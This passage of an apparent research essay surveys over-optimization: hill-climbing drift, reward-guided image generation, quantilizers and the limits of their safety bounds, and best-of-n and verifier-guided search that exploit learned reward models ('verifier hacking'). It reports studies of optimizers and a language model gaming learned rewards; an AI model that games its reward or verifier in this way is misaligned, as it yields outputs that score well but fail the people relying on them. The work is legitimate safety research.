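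According to Arbital, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the related observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Suppose the score is x + 0.01y, where x and y are independent standard normal variables. Among samples with scores in the top billionth, y averages only about 0.06. A maximizer, however, pushes y as far as it will go, because any increase in y raises the score.

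Variables that don't affect the score can also drift. Suppose only one of 1,001 standard normal variables affects the score. A hill climb adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every variable and accepts the change if the score rises. After about 150 evaluations, half of them accepted, the score reaches 6, a one-in-a-billion value. The accepted changes also raise the variance of each of the other 1,000 variables from 1 to about 1.75. Together, those variables diverge from the base distribution by about 95 nats, compared with 20.7 nats for conditioning on a score of at least 6. Ordinary sampling would produce values this spread out with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

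Preventing this drift doesn't require extra evaluations. In subset simulation, the moves for standard normal variables shrink each value slightly before adding noise, so irrelevant variables keep their original distribution.

Rewarding likelihood helps only if the reward has enough weight. The weight was too low in Warner and colleagues' stress tests of the truck, and again when Yang and colleagues set their penalty too low and their language model collapsed.

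*Are we really tilting?* (2026) examines the same difficulty in image generation. Reward guidance is meant to multiply the base density by e^(λr), where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the guidance. This tilts the distribution towards high rewards while still favoring likely images. In practice, stronger guidance often produces unrealistic or degenerate images. The paper proves, for normal distributions, that estimating the guidance from a limited number of samples, as most implementations do, causes significant over-optimization. The images then depart further from the base distribution than exact tilting would require. The paper proposes correcting this with a schedule that weakens the guidance by a calculated amount at each stage.

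Quantilizers are designed to preserve typicality. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes an agent that ranks its options by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. The top options keep their original proportions. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if disasters have a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which options are disastrous, but the base distribution must already be reasonably safe.

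A quantilizer could pick from the top 1% by drawing options at random until one qualifies, which takes about a hundred draws on average. If the top fraction q is 10⁻⁹, random drawing becomes impractical, but subset simulation could approximate the same distribution in thousands of runs. The guarantee that risk grows by at most a factor of 1/q would then be worthless, because multiplying a one-in-a-million risk by a billion gives a bound above 1. A faster algorithm doesn't change this bound, so the protection has to come from choosing a large q. An approximate sampler can also violate the bound. If it reaches only a hundredth of the top options, it makes those options 100/q times as likely as random drawing would, rather than 1/q times.

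Accepting the first option that is good enough can fail in the same way. If the options arrive at random, the first acceptable one is a fair draw from all acceptable options, as with a quantilizer. But Arbital points out that if any stage of the process that proposes options maximizes something, even something as minor as saving disk space, the result can still be extreme. Arbital therefore treats limited optimization as an open problem.

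### Directed search and best-of-n on learned scores

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing the initial noise from which a diffusion model generates an image. One method, best-of-n, tried many random noises and kept the one whose image a classifier scored highest. As the number of tries grew, individual images improved on a standard quality measure, but the images as a group became less varied and eventually collapsed towards similar ones. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking".

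They then tested a directed search that starts from one random noise, tries several others nearby, moves to the best, and repeats. They argue that it is less likely to overfit the classifier than best-of-n, because best-of-n can choose from the whole space of noises while the local search changes its candidate only slightly each time. Directed search therefore does not always go to greater extremes, because a short search with small steps stays close to an ordinary starting point. A search that followed the score's exact slope had no significant advantage on their main image benchmark, although each step took more computation.

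*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that directed search can lose its advantage over repeated independent sampling as the budget grows. A learned verifier scored partial solutions to mathematics problems, and the search continued the highest-scoring ones. In one setting, directed search initially performed over 20% better, but this advantage disappeared with more samples. In another, repeated sampling overtook it at four samples, and directed search was about 20% behind at 32. The gap was larger on harder problems. These results measure mathematical performance, so they don't show that directed search failed to reach high verifier scores. It may have reached them on wrong solutions, or discarded correct ones early because the verifier underrated them.

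Best-of-n also becomes unreliable when n is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that while n is small, the learned reward tracks quality and the chosen answers improve. When n is very large, sampling produces unusual answers unlike those the reward was trained on, and the reward no longer tracks quality. The paper's remedy is pessimism about the reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also finds that more sampling can make answers worse, and emphasizes the base model's coverage, which is roughly how much probability the model already gives to good answers. With good coverage, a small n is enough.

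The bound of n × b still holds in all these cases, but it may give little protection. If flawed answers that receive a high reward make up one in a thousand of the base model's outputs, a few thousand draws will usually include one, even without directed search.

The tests by Yang and colleagues show how far a search can move from the base distribution more directly than the mathematics and image experiments, which measure the quality of the results. The rarest word in their comparison of methods would have had about a 0.05% chance of appearing even once in 38,400 texts from the original model. After training on that many texts, the altered model produced the word in about a quarter of its output.
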